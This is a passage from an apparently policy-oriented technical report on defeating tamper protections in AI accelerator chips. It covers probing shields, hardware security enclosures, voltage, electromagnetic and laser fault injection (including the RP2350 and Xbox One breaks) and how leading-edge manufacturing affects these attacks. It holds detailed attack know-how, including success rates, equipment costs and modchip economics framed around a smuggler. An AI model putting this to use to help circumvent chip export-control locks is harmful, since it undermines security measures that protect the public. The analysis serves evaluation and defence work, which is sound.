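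Wang, Shi and colleagues apply this test to a 32 nm design library in *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Anti-probing Solutions*. They add a margin (here about 0.12 micrometres) on each side of the hole, because a hole too close to a shield wire can change the timing of the wire's signal. The table uses their wire spacings and a target 5 micrometres down.

| Shield wires repeat every | Room for a hole | Ratio 5 (1 μm hole) | Ratio 10 (0.5 μm hole) | Ratio 20 (0.25 μm hole) |
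|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 μm | 0.32 μm | Blocked | Blocked | Fits |
| 1.22 μm | 0.93 μm | Blocked | Fits | Fits |
| 2.43 μm | 2.0 μm | Fits | Fits | Fits |

A shield that passes the test today can fail when a finer instrument becomes available, and the owner cannot upgrade the mesh on a finished chip.

The same formula gives the highest aspect ratio a shield can withstand, which is the depth divided by the room for a hole. In the 32 nm library, a shield on the sixth metal layer protects wires on the lowest layer against ratios up to 9.0. For a shield on the ninth layer, where the wires are much farther apart, the limit falls to 3.3. Wires directly beneath a shield get very little protection, with a limit of only 1.8 for a wire one layer below the sixth-layer shield.

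*A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks* (Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2016) gives 8.3 as the best ratio available, while Wang and colleagues later put it at about 10. The sixth-layer shield would pass at 8.3 but fail at about 10. Kömmerling and Kuhn had already reported a ratio of 12 in 1999, so a narrow pass is not good evidence that a shield is secure.

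Two practical limits favour the defender. The attacker usually has to fill the hole with metal to make a contact, and the gas that supplies the metal does not easily reach the bottom of a very narrow hole. Helium beams are finer than the usual gallium beams but remove material much more slowly. However, most digital shields react only when a wire is completely cut, so an attacker who can safely nick the wires has more room than the table suggests.

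### What it costs to get past a shield

Attackers have also defeated shields by rerouting the monitored wires around an opening, or avoided them by approaching from the back of the chip. Briais and colleagues write that attackers could bypass some commercial shields at "an affordable price" because their regular layouts were easy to guess. The best public figure for the time needed is Tarnovsky's six or seven hours per chip, which included getting past the mesh but not the months he spent developing the attack.

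A denser shield over a larger target would take more work to bypass. Wang and colleagues calculate that uncovering all the wires that carry an encryption key in their test design would require 247 new connections with a single-layer shield, and 495 with two layers whose wires run at right angles. At a guessed ten minutes per connection, that is about 41 or 83 hours of FIB time, which a state laboratory could easily provide.

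Spoiled samples would cost more. If each connection succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the chip, all 247 connections succeed on 8% of chips, and all 495 on 0.7%. For each success, the attacker would ruin about 11 accelerators with 247 connections, or 144 with 495. At $55,000 each, the ruined accelerators would cost $600,000 or $7.9 million.

These figures apply to an attacker who wants to expose the whole key at once. An attacker who wants to force the result of a licence check may need to reach only one wire, and making one small opening is far cheaper. A shield therefore protects a secret carried on many wires better than it protects a single yes-or-no signal, unless the designer spreads the check over many signals.

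Briais and colleagues propose routing the shield wires at random, so an attacker can't easily tell which pieces belong to the same wire. They concede that this is a form of "security by obscurity" and makes only the first attack harder. An attacker who has mapped the shield once can reuse the map on every chip with the same layout, so random routing would do little to protect the rest of a smuggler's stock.

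The alarm circuit is another weak point. Wang and colleagues note that designers tend to treat the problem as solved once the shield produces an alarm signal, but a FIB can also alter the circuit that carries that signal. The comparator and its output therefore need as much protection as the key.

The most serious problem for an accelerator is that a conventional shield covers the front of the die, while opening the package exposes the back. In 2017 Wang and colleagues knew of no adequate defence against probing from the back. Optical probing is especially hard to detect because the laser does not cut into the chip. One proposed remedy is to join two dies back to back so that neither back is exposed, but this would obstruct cooling.

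Shi and colleagues argue that a shield can be worthwhile even if a well-equipped attacker will eventually beat it, because it keeps out attackers without a good FIB and delays the others while the secret loses value. For accelerators, the argument about delay applies only to the months spent developing the attack, since a few extra hours on each later chip would make little difference.

### iPROBE: shields inside the circuit

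iPROBE, a design method from the University of Florida, addresses two of these problems by moving the shield into the middle of the wiring and adding another below it. Software groups the gates that handle a secret into a compact block and routes their wires through the middle metal layers. It then runs other signals from the same circuit above and below the block and uses those wires as shields. Comparators check each shield signal against a copy, and the software places the comparators under the shields too.

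*iPROBE V2* (Gao, Wang and colleagues) simulated this on an AES encryption circuit with 256 protected wires. *iPROBE* (Gao, Rahman and colleagues) improved the method and simulated it on four ciphers. The percentages below are for circuits with shields on both sides and are increases over the unprotected circuit.

| Design | Protected wires | Timing | Area | Power | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
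| AES, *iPROBE V2* | 256 | 0.56% | 1.86% | 7.18% | 23.69% |
| AES, *iPROBE* | 256 | 0.75% | 1.16% | 7.28% | 13.17% |
| DES | 496 | 0.96% | 1.56% | 7.89% | 19.25% |
| Simon | 112 | 0.36% | 0.80% | 2.56% | 11.98% |
| Present | 80 | 0.22% | 0.61% | 2.34% | 9.27% |

These increases are for circuits of roughly 7,000 to 19,000 gates. The same protection around a small security block would add almost nothing to a die with tens of billions of transistors.

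The protection is only partial. The shields reduced the area through which an attacker could reach the protected wires by nearly 80%, and to zero from the front against FIBs with low aspect ratios. But space for wires is limited, so the software has to spread the shields out. With shields on both sides, the best front-side limit in the 32 nm simulations was an aspect ratio of about 3, far below the 10 that good instruments reach. Back-side limits were higher, from about 4 to 11 for the layout with its front shield on the eighth metal layer. Up to a fifth of the sensitive wiring ran in the lowest two layers, which the back-side shield doesn't cover.

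Gao and colleagues also made a 65 nm test chip with an ordinary AES circuit and a protected one, and drilled from the front towards six wires in each. All six holes in the protected circuit hit shield wires, so the comparators "should" have detected them, but the team did not demonstrate an alarm on a running chip.

The test was also fairly undemanding. The team targeted wires that were little exposed in the protected layout, and their FIB milled holes about 1.7 micrometres deep and 0.74 micrometres wide at the top, an aspect ratio of only about 2.3. At a ratio of 10, a hole of the same depth would be 0.17 micrometres wide and could miss wires that the wider hole hit. The experiment supports the claim that designers can manufacture internal shields, but it provides no silicon evidence about attacks from the back of the chip or with a top-class instrument.

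### Sensors on the die

A probing detector senses the needle rather than the hole. *Invasive Attacks*, a research page from the Technical University of Munich, explains that a needle adds a tiny capacitance to the wire it touches, which slows the signal. The chip can measure this delay and raise an alarm, even if the needle comes from the back. However, manufacturing differences also change a wire's speed, and this problem gets worse as chips shrink. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the secret from unmonitored wires, or use a laser, which adds no capacitance for the detector to measure.

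Designers can also make a single needle useless by splitting each secret bit into several pieces. To split a bit *x* in two, the chip generates a random bit *r* and keeps *r* and *x* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ means XOR. Each piece alone looks random, so the attacker has to read both in the same clock cycle. The chip must then compute on the pieces without recombining them, which turns one AND gate into four AND gates and four XOR gates. The overhead grows roughly with the square of the number of needles the design must resist. Wang and colleagues consider this overhead prohibitive and point out that a FIB can add contacts for more needles.

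Other sensors look for the conditions of an attack:

- **Light sensors** detect that somebody has opened the package. Wang and colleagues call such measures dated and not particularly effective. An attacker may also be able to keep the die dark.
- **Voltage and temperature sensors** raise an alarm when the chip leaves its normal operating range, and work alongside the glitch detectors that watch for very brief disturbances. They can't detect an attack carried out at normal voltage and temperature, and, as *Chypnosis* showed, a sudden enough voltage drop can beat the alarm.
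- **Thinning sensors** would detect that somebody has removed silicon from the back. They would suit an accelerator well, but TUM lists the detection of back-side polishing as a research topic.
- **Charge sensors** would record the electric charge that a FIB leaves on the chip while the operator looks for the target. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had tested well how they cope with noise and changing conditions.

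Nearly all these defences need power to respond, so an attacker can open, thin and cut the chip while it is off. A chip that tests its shield at start-up, before loading any secret, can still detect the damage when power returns, so the attacker must then repair the mesh or defeat the test. A charge sensor records evidence of tampering without power, but nothing can read it until the chip restarts, and the attacker might reset the sensor before then.

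Shields and sensors on the die can make it harder to tap or alter a working accelerator, but they can't protect a key that remains readable when the chip has no power. An attacker who reads permanent memory directly, as IOActive did, doesn't have to turn the chip on again.

### Enclosures that erase keys

Banks and certificate authorities keep valuable keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers inside a protective enclosure. A typical design surrounds the circuit board with a mesh of conductive tracks, often sealed in resin, and adds sensors for movement, light or temperature. A small processor monitors the mesh and sensors, and erases the keys if it detects a break-in. It runs on battery power, so it keeps working when the main power is off.

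The keys are safest in battery-backed memory, because an attacker who disables the battery also loses the keys. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide for European evaluators on scoring attacks on such devices, lists the battery, the mesh and the monitoring processor as separate targets.

An enclosure is also built at a much larger scale than a shield on the die. ENISA rates drills, needles and syringes as standard equipment, and warns evaluators not to underestimate a patient attacker with steady hands. An attacker may therefore need skill and practice, but not a state laboratory, to get through a poor enclosure. A good enclosure adds a stage before the attacker reaches the chip, and an attacker who makes a mistake there loses the key.

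Erasing a key is useful only if the holder needs that key. If an accelerator keeps computing without its location key, erasing that key only stops it from answering location checks. The enclosure is a stronger safeguard if the alarm erases a key the accelerator needs to run, such as the one that decrypts its firmware.

Some proposals would put whole AI servers in enclosures of this kind, where the practical costs would be much greater than for a bank's security module:

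- **False alarms.** Suppose 100,000 accelerators sit in 12,500 enclosures, eight to a box, and each box has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a false alarm. About a dozen boxes would erase their keys each year, putting some 100 accelerators out of use until somebody restored them. Less sensitive sensors would reduce the losses but give an attacker more room.
- **Batteries.** A flat battery has the same effect as an attack, so operators would have to maintain the batteries even in spare servers and during shipping.
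- **Heat.** Air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure, and every opening is a place that the mesh must protect in some other way.
- **Servicing.** Replacing a failed part inside the box would trigger the alarm. Somebody would have to be able to authorise the repair and reload the keys, and a smuggler could try to pass off a failed attack as a broken fan.

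## Disturbing a running chip with lasers and electromagnetic pulses

Fault injection briefly disturbs a running chip to cause an error the attacker can exploit. It leaves the wiring intact and needs neither the holes nor the probe needles that shields and probing detectors respond to.

### How a fault gets past a check

A chip computes in steps set by a clock. At each tick, storage cells called flip-flops capture the values the logic gates have just produced. If the supply voltage dips just before a tick, the gates slow down, and some flip-flops capture a wrong or outdated value. An electromagnetic pulse has a similar effect on one region of the chip. A laser pulse frees electric charge in the silicon, which can flip a stored bit. If the wrong value is part of an instruction, the processor may do something harmless instead, effectively skipping a step in the program.

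Forging a digital signature is infeasible, but secure boot is still fragile because the program that checks the signature reduces the result to yes or no and then acts on it. *Keyless Entry* (2025) describes a routine of this kind in a storage chip, which compares two authentication codes and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An attacker only has to turn the 0 into a 1, or make the processor skip the line that acts on it. Keysight, a test-equipment company, reports in its *Security Highlight* that 20 lines of code can easily contain 20 places where a fault would help an attacker.

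Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, but the attacker can restart it and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the chip allows *r* attempts per second, success takes 1/(*pr*) seconds on average. At one attempt per second, a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success takes about 17 minutes on average.

### Voltage, electromagnetic and laser methods compared

| Method | What it disturbs | Preparation | Equipment | Repeating it |
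|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Everything on one power supply | Often changes to the circuit board; the package stays shut | Under $1,000 | Easy to automate; a small device can stay on the board |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The region under a small coil | Access to the top of the package | A pulse generator and coil, with open-source designs available | The coil must return to the same spot |
| Laser | As little as one bit | The back of the die must be exposed | Under €1,000 to about $250,000 | Very consistent once aligned, but every chip must be opened |

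*Black-Box Laser Fault Injection* rates the electromagnetic and laser methods as more precise but more demanding. It also says that semi-invasive attacks take far less research effort than invasive ones, with some weaknesses found within a week.

A fault in secure boot usually lasts only until the next restart. A laser is therefore most useful for obtaining something permanent, such as a key or a copy of the start-up code, because repeating the fault at every restart would require a laser bench beside each server. Voltage attacks are suited to a "modchip", a small circuit that repeats the fault at every start-up. Modchips typically cost less than $100, according to Keysight.

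### The RP2350 challenge

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked RP2350, the microcontroller whose antifuses IOActive read with an ion beam. The chip has four glitch detectors, which reset it when they sense a disturbance, and a coprocessor that double-checks critical steps and adds random delays. Nobody won within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winners, and the company paid each the full $20,000.

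IOActive was one of the four. The other three injected faults, as did Hextree, a team Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks.

| Who | Method | What it defeated | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen, independent | Voltage | The stored settings that switch off debugging | Well under $1,000 |
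| Marius Muench, University of Birmingham | Voltage | The rule that only signed software may restart the chip at an address of its choice | Inexpensive voltage equipment |
| Kévin Courdesses, independent | Laser | The signature check: the chip checked a genuine program, then ran an altered one | Home-built laser, under €1,000 |
| Thomas Roth and Hextree | Electromagnetic, two faults | The lock on the secret memory | Pulse generator and coil |

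Cullen got past the glitch detectors by disturbing a power supply that they don't monitor. Muench attacked while the chip ran on a slower clock than the one the detectors were calibrated for. The laser and electromagnetic faults were too localised to trigger detectors elsewhere on the die. None of the attacks was quick, and Muench called the work a "multi-month project" with many dead ends.

The detectors work against a plain voltage attack. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) tested them with a simple program that repeatedly ran the vulnerable instruction. With the detectors effectively off, almost 14% of the best-tuned glitches succeeded. At the highest sensitivity, about one in 625,000 did. At 30 attempts per second, the detectors increased the average wait for a successful glitch from a quarter of a second to just under six hours. IOActive expects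 that breaking a real target with software defences could take several months with the same method, though it acknowledges that Cullen and Muench found easier routes.

### Whether the repaired chip held

Raspberry Pi conceded that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults and the cost of laser attacks. In July 2025 it released a revised chip, the A4, and withdrew the remaining stock of the original. The A4's hardened start-up program and new circuitry around the antifuse memory together block all four fault attacks, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, but the antifuses themselves can still be read.

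The company had sold more than half a million boards by then. Owners of the original chip can turn off some of the vulnerable features, but they can't replace the start-up program, which is built into the silicon. An accelerator maker would have the same problem with every chip it had already shipped.

The A4 had been out for about a year when Antoine Plin, an intern at the hardware-wallet company Ledger, reported a successful attack on it to Raspberry Pi in July 2026. He published the attack in November as *Shoot on (Core)Sight*. It targets the circuit that controls debugging rather than the start-up program. The chip stores its "debugging disabled" setting in eight copies, so a single flipped bit can't change it. But a separate register, a small group of flip-flops, can override that setting while the chip runs, and it has no such redundancy. Plin changed this register with laser pulses,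 even with the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity, and recovered a 128-bit test secret. Once calibrated, the laser could re-enable debugging in as little as five seconds.

The equipment cost about $250,000, far more than the equipment for any of the fault attacks on the original chip. Plin also calibrated the laser and carried out the attack on the same chip, so the experiment doesn't show how much recalibration another copy of the chip would need. Still, the repair fixed the known vulnerabilities but left another one.

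Raspberry Pi's cipher has held up better against attempts to extract its key by measuring power use. The company's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that a second contest, which invited such attempts, had no winner after nearly six months. Raspberry Pi then removed one of the defences to make the contest easier.

### The price of a laser

A professional laser station costs up to $150,000, and workable budget systems start at about $10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking*. The article also describes the RayV Lite, an open-source design that costs about $500 to build. The security company Fraktal has released plans for another that costs under €500, according to *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*. Courdesses's system cost more than either, but there is better evidence that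 it works, because it won an open contest against a chip with working defences.

Courdesses used a cheap laser and needed only to disrupt one instruction, which hitting any of many spots on a processor may do. Plin had to set particular bits in a particular register and used a far more expensive set-up. A state laboratory therefore has only a small advantage over a hobbyist when a rough fault is enough, and a larger one when the attack requires control over single bits.

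The laser may be one of the smaller expenses in attacking an accelerator. A €1,000 system costs about 2% as much as one Rubin accelerator, and the attacker still has to open the package without destroying the chip and find the right spot to target.

### Finding the target first

A laser spot covers a tiny part of a die, and the attacker has to find the right place and the right moment. In *Combining Image Processing and Laser Fault Injections for Characterizing a Hardware AES*, Courbon, Fournier and colleagues (2015) shortened the search on a hardware version of AES by imaging the circuit first.

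The method uses two copies of the chip. The researchers stripped the first down to its transistors and photographed it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Flip-flops tend to be the largest standard cells, so software could find them without working out what the other gates did. The researchers then used an infrared camera to match the SEM image to the second, working chip, and fired the laser only at the flip-flops. *From an overview of hardware reverse engineering techniques to the practical evaluation* (Courbon, 2018) shows that one pulse could set or clear a single bit of a 90 nm register, depending on the pulse's position and strength.

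Hepp and colleagues report that this made the attack several hundred times faster, although knowledge of the cipher's design and timing also contributed. If the attack is 300 times faster, a search that would have taken ten months takes one day. The method requires destroying one chip, but that chip doesn't have to work.

These faults can also reveal a key. A wrong bit in the middle of an encryption changes the output in a way that depends on the key, so an attacker who compares correct and faulty outputs can work out the key without reading the memory that stores it.

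Plin found the target without destroying a second chip. Transistors glow faintly in infrared when they switch. Plin made the chip flip chosen bits repeatedly, photographed the glow through the back of the die, and subtracted images taken while the chip flipped other bits. Five comparisons took about 11 hours each. The laser then had to scan only 0.006% of the logic area to find two useful spots. But Plin had to run custom test programs on the chip, which someone holding an accelerator normally can't do on its security processor.

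### What defences cost the attacker

Designers can repeat a check, so that the attacker needs two faults in one run, and add random delays, so that the attacker doesn't know when to inject a fault. The table assumes that a well-timed fault works 1% of the time, that faults are independent, and that the attacker can make one attempt per second.

| Defence | Average attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
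| One check | 100 | 2 minutes |
| Two checks | 10,000 | 3 hours |
| Two checks, each after one of 10 random delays | 1 million | 12 days |
| Two checks, each after one of 100 random delays | 100 million | 3 years |

Real attackers often do better than this. Hextree found that measurements from outside the RP2350 could reveal its random delays, and an attacker who can react to them in time again needs only three hours. Hextree's double fault also worked with "reasonable reliability".

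Dedicated security chips have failed in the same way. Olivier Hériveaux, also at Ledger, broke a Microchip secure memory with one laser fault in 2020. Its successor performs two security tests, and *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) shows how two faults during a single command beat both. The second test made the attack harder, but a private company's laboratory could still carry it out. *DeepCover DS28C36* (Abdellatif and Hériveaux) describes a double laser fault attack on a rival product from Analog Devices.

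Another defence is to store "yes" and "no" as long patterns that differ in many bits, or to add error-correcting bits, so that a single flipped bit produces an invalid value and the chip stops. This helps most against precise faults. Plin found that a pulse often cleared the whole register, so a designer should never let all zeros mean "allow". The A4 failed at the last circuit that acts on the answer, so the protection has to cover that circuit too.

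A chip can also limit how quickly it restarts. At one attempt every ten seconds, IOActive's glitch, which succeeds once in 625,000 attempts, would take an average of 72 days rather than six hours. A ten-second delay would probably be acceptable in an accelerator, because data centres rarely restart their servers.

### From a microcontroller to an accelerator

The RP2350 costs about a dollar, and its makers published its start-up code. No published attack appears to have disturbed the security processor of a data-centre accelerator. The closest evidence comes from attacks on a phone processor and a games console.

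Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 4 nm process. Two engineers used electromagnetic pulses and open-source tools, without removing the chip from its circuit board. They didn't have the start-up code, but a lucky fault made the chip send out all of it. They started in February 2025 and had full control of the processor by early May. The attack can be tried about once per second, and between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeed, so taking over a phone takes a few minutes.

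So a complex chip made with an advanced manufacturing process can still be vulnerable to fault attacks. But MediaTek replied that it considers electromagnetic faults out of scope for a consumer product and had not specifically hardened this chip against them. An accelerator designed to enforce export controls should be harder to break.

The Xbox One is a better test of a hardened design. Its main chip contains a small security processor that starts first and checks everything else, much as an accelerator's would. Microsoft gave this processor random delays, error-correcting protection for instructions, and no working debug port. The design withstood public attacks for 12 years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that Markus Gaasedelen broke it in 2026 with two voltage glitches in one start-up. Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so the pair succeeds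 about once in 10,000 attempts, but finding the right settings took millions of trial runs. Microsoft can't patch the flaw because it is in permanent start-up code. The attack is limited to the original console, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026).

Twelve years passed before anyone publicly broke the console's protection, which is far longer than an accelerator lock needs to last. But a state laboratory with a reason to attack the console might have succeeded much sooner.

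Other recent attacks target different parts of AI hardware. *FATCAT* (2026) injects physical faults into two AI devices built for use outside data centres and leaves other platforms to future work. Paganini (2026), in *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, reports that an attacker can use software alone to flip bits in a graphics processor's memory and take over the computer. Neither result shows that an accelerator's secure boot would fail.

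Microchip's *SAMA5D44 Fault Injection Vulnerability* (2026), which disclosed a voltage attack on one of the company's processors, called preventing physical access the most effective protection. This standard advice does not help against a smuggler, who already has the chip. A voltage or electromagnetic attack may not even require opening the package.

The attacker would lose few accelerators in the process, since a failed fault normally just crashes the chip, although a strong laser pulse can occasionally damage it. If an attacker found a voltage fault that reliably let altered firmware start, fitting 1,000 accelerators with $100 modchips would cost $100,000. Even at $1,000 each, the modchips would cost $1 million, which is less than 2% of what the accelerators are worth and less than the $2.8–4.2 million of machine time needed to edit every chip with a focused ion beam (FIB).

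## How leading-edge manufacturing changes the difficulty

Recent AI accelerators come from process nodes that manufacturers call 7 nm to 3 nm. Most published attacks are on older chips.

| Method | Example | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Reading antifuses with a focused ion beam (FIB) | RP2350 microcontroller | 40 nm |
| Laser fault injection | RP2350 microcontroller | 40 nm |
| Optical probing with an infrared laser | Kintex-7 programmable chip | 28 nm |
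| Laser reading of battery-backed memory | Programmable chips | 20 nm |
| X-ray imaging | Tiny sample of a commercial chip | 7 nm |
| Electromagnetic fault injection | MediaTek phone processor | 4 nm |

Of these, only the electromagnetic attack took control of a chip of the same generation as an AI accelerator, and it doesn't require the attacker to find or touch any wires.

The finest wires repeat about every 90 nm on a 28 nm chip and about every 23 nm on a 3 nm chip, so they are about four times closer together, even though the ratio of the node names is about nine.

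Academic work on recovering circuits is just as far behind. Karadağ and colleagues charted the smallest node studied in each of 40 papers, leaving out studies of chips older than the 500 nm generation. Most cover nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four cover FinFET transistors, introduced around 2012, and none covers gate-all-around transistors, introduced around 2022. Another 39 papers don't disclose the node.

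### Two explanations for the gap

Perhaps nobody can do this work on newer chips, or perhaps those who can don't publish it. The 39 undisclosed nodes show how much the literature leaves out. Karadağ and colleagues write that sample preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, so practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks. A university without the equipment can't publish results from a 3 nm chip, even if the work is feasible.

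But a lack of published results is weak evidence of success, since a laboratory that tried and failed would probably publish nothing either. Chipmakers provide better evidence because they have to examine their own newest chips, and they describe some of that work at engineering conferences.

### What chipmakers do to their own chips

A chipmaker can't sell a new design until it can find out why early samples fail, so someone has to build suitable instruments for each new node, usually before the chips reach customers. Nvidia has its own failure-analysis team, which works on chips such as the 80-billion-transistor Hopper.

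These teams already work at the nodes that accelerators use. Dickson (2024), in the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, shows a signal read by laser from a transistor in a dense 5 nm circuit. *CAD Alignment Methodologies for Accurate and Reliable Optical Fault Isolation* (Schlangen, Bhattacherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia engineers' use of lasers to probe 3 nm chips. The programme of ASM International's *52nd International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2026) lists IBM case studies of failures in 2 nm memory.

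Laboratories also sell circuit edits at these nodes. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) acknowledges that many experts think FIB edits are no longer feasible below 20 nm, then advertises edits at "the single digit nanometer scale". The company offers hundreds of edited samples, so the process is evidently repeatable. Thermo Fisher, which makes microscopes and FIB instruments, markets a circuit-edit system for gate-all-around chips.

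Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the most common FIB tools cannot resolve features below 7 nm. This is compatible with EAG's claim, because specialist laboratories own less common tools and an edit doesn't have to be on the finest wires. Small features probably keep out an attacker who rents an ordinary FIB, but they offer little protection against one who can buy the instruments chipmakers use.

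Chipmakers do have several advantages over an attacker, though:

- **Design files.** An engineer lines up the microscope image with the chip's layout to see which wire is where. An attacker has to recover or steal that layout. Even legitimate engineers can struggle to get the files for another company's die, according to an August 2025 article in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*.
- **Test modes.** The maker can put the chip into a chosen state and repeat one operation for hours. An accelerator's security processor should refuse to do that for its holder.
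- **Modest goals.** An edited prototype only has to show that a repair works. A smuggler's accelerator has to run hot for years.

Even with these advantages, edits sometimes fail. A 2023 guide from ASM International, the engineering society that runs the conference, warns beginners that not even experts succeed every time.

Chipmakers' work fills only part of the gap in publications. It shows that people can image, measure and edit circuits at 5 nm and below, but not that anyone has recovered an unknown netlist from a 3 nm chip, because a chipmaker already has the netlist and has no reason to try.

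### Smaller wires

Smaller wires make imaging slower because the images need finer pixels, and they make recognition less reliable because a smaller speck of dust can hide a connection. They also make probe tips harder to use. ASM International's roadmap for failure analysis notes the difficulty of landing several tips on tiny structures at once.

Chipmakers get around this with nanoprobing, in which an operator strips the chip down to the layer of interest and places very fine needles on individual transistors under an electron microscope. Thermo Fisher's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* states that this raises the success rate of physical failure analysis at the newest nodes from less than 5% to more than 90%. Thermo Fisher sells nanoprobing equipment, which may color its figures, but chipmakers do use the method regularly.

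Nanoprobing can't tap a running accelerator, because the operator first removes the chip's wiring, but it could help an attacker read antifuses. One of IBM's 2026 conference papers covers nanoprobing and voltage contrast in gate-all-around chips, the latter being the effect IOActive used to read the RP2350's antifuses. An attacker would still have to expose and map the cells, as IOActive did, but the basic measurement seems possible on an accelerator.

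Lasers face a limit set by the wavelength of light. A microscope can separate two points about

wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

apart, where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Chambers, in *Failure Analysis in the AI Era*, a presentation by an Nvidia vice president, shows a graphics processor imaged through a lens with an aperture of 3.3. With a common infrared wavelength of 1,064 nm, such a lens would resolve about 160 nm. That is roughly two wire spacings on a 28 nm chip and seven on a 3 nm chip, so the laser often picks up several signals together.

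Engineers use the layout to work out which transistor a signal came from. Schlangen, Bhattacherjee and colleagues report that this work already slowed engineers noticeably at 5 nm and slows them significantly more at 3 nm. An attacker without the layout would have even more trouble.

Visible light has a shorter wavelength than infrared and gives a sharper image, but silicon absorbs it. A November 2023 column in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* says the die must therefore be thinned to less than 5 micrometres, and calls this "highly challenging and risky". Thermo Fisher sells a visible-light system for chips made on sub-10 nm processes and says it does not require ultra-thin silicon, so the risk may depend on the instrument.

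Laser faults become less precise for the same reason, since a spot of the same size covers more storage cells on a denser chip. *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) cites experiments that changed single bits at 90 nm and 45 nm, with some limitations at 45 nm. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* warns that a strong pulse can disturb several places at once, or trigger an internal short circuit that leaves the chip unresponsive. The loss of precision matters most to an attacker who, like Plin, has to set particular bits.

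Voltage and electromagnetic fault attacks don't require targeting a single wire, so smaller wires do little to stop them. Newer chips also run at lower voltages and store less charge per bit, which may make them easier to disturb.

### More metal layers

A modern processor has 15 to 20 layers of wiring, according to the Belgian research institute imec. Each extra layer is another to remove and photograph, and it makes the lowest wires harder to reach from the front.

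The extra wiring doesn't obstruct an attacker who works from the back of the die. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) explains that engineers developed optical methods for the back because the front was filling up with metal. The chip industry therefore spent two decades improving the instruments best suited to attacking an accelerator, whose package exposes that side.

### FinFET and gate-all-around transistors

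In older chips, current flows through a flat strip of silicon, and the gate that switches it lies on top. In a FinFET, the strip stands on edge as a thin fin, with the gate wrapped around three sides. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin sheets, and the gate surrounds each one completely.

For an analyst who wants the netlist, these shapes are mainly an inconvenience, because software trained on flat transistors must be retrained to recognize the new cells. Microscopes can already resolve these transistors. *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors* (2025) uses ptychography, with electrons instead of X-rays, to study them at atomic scale. But the method needs extremely thin slices, so it is useful for examining a few transistors but not for mapping a whole security block.

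FinFETs haven't stopped attacks on running chips. Dickson's laser signal came from a 5 nm FinFET, and the 4 nm phone processor that Ledger took over also uses FinFETs. Less is public about gate-all-around chips. IBM presented work on laser imaging of them in October 2026, according to the programme in ASM International's *Die Level Fault Isolation I* (2026). Moving the power wiring, which usually accompanies the switch to gate-all-around, matters more than the new transistor shape.

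### Power delivery from the back

Chips have traditionally carried power and signals through the same stack of wiring on the front of the die. Back-side power delivery moves the power lines to the back. Intel (2026) says its version, PowerVia, connects this coarser wiring to the transistors through tiny vertical links in every standard cell.

Metal then covers both sides of the transistors and blocks infrared light. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) states that laser probing and photon emission "will no longer work" on such chips. Photon emission is the faint glow that Plin used to find a target on the RP2350. The metal should also block a laser fault aimed at the transistors. This is the clearest case of newer manufacturing removing an attacker's method, because chipmakers can no longer use it either.

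They are replacing it with several others, including electron-beam probing, in which an electron beam reads the voltage on an exposed wire of a running chip. According to Chambers, this depends heavily on FIB work to expose the wire, the chip has to run and stay cool inside a vacuum chamber, and significant development is still under way.

X-rays can pass through the metal. Oh, Wang and Von Haartman (2026), in *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors*, used a beam about 1.6 micrometres wide to slow transistors in a gate-all-around Intel chip with back-side power. They traced a defect to particular storage cells by watching how the chip's behaviour changed. An attacker might use the same effect to disturb a buried circuit. But the slowdown accumulates and mostly persists, so careless use would damage the accelerator. A beam this wide also covers many transistors.

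Intel seems to have had working debugging methods early. According to I-Connect007's *With PowerVia, Intel Achieves a Chipmaking Breakthrough*, designers hid errors in a test chip without telling the engineers debugging it, who found them. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete process for finding faults in these chips.

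Back-side power may even help an attacker who uses needles or a FIB. In Chambers's diagram, the chip's power and input-output connections are on the back, which faces the package base. The front faces outwards, under a plain piece of silicon that supports the die. An attacker who removed this support would reach the upper signal wires first while the chip stayed attached to its power supply, which is almost impossible on today's accelerators.

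Most local signals would still lie under more than ten layers of metal. Removing the support would also make cooling harder, in a design that already traps heat by placing the transistors between two stacks of wiring. An active shield would become more useful, because a mesh on the front of the die would again lie between the attacker and the circuit.

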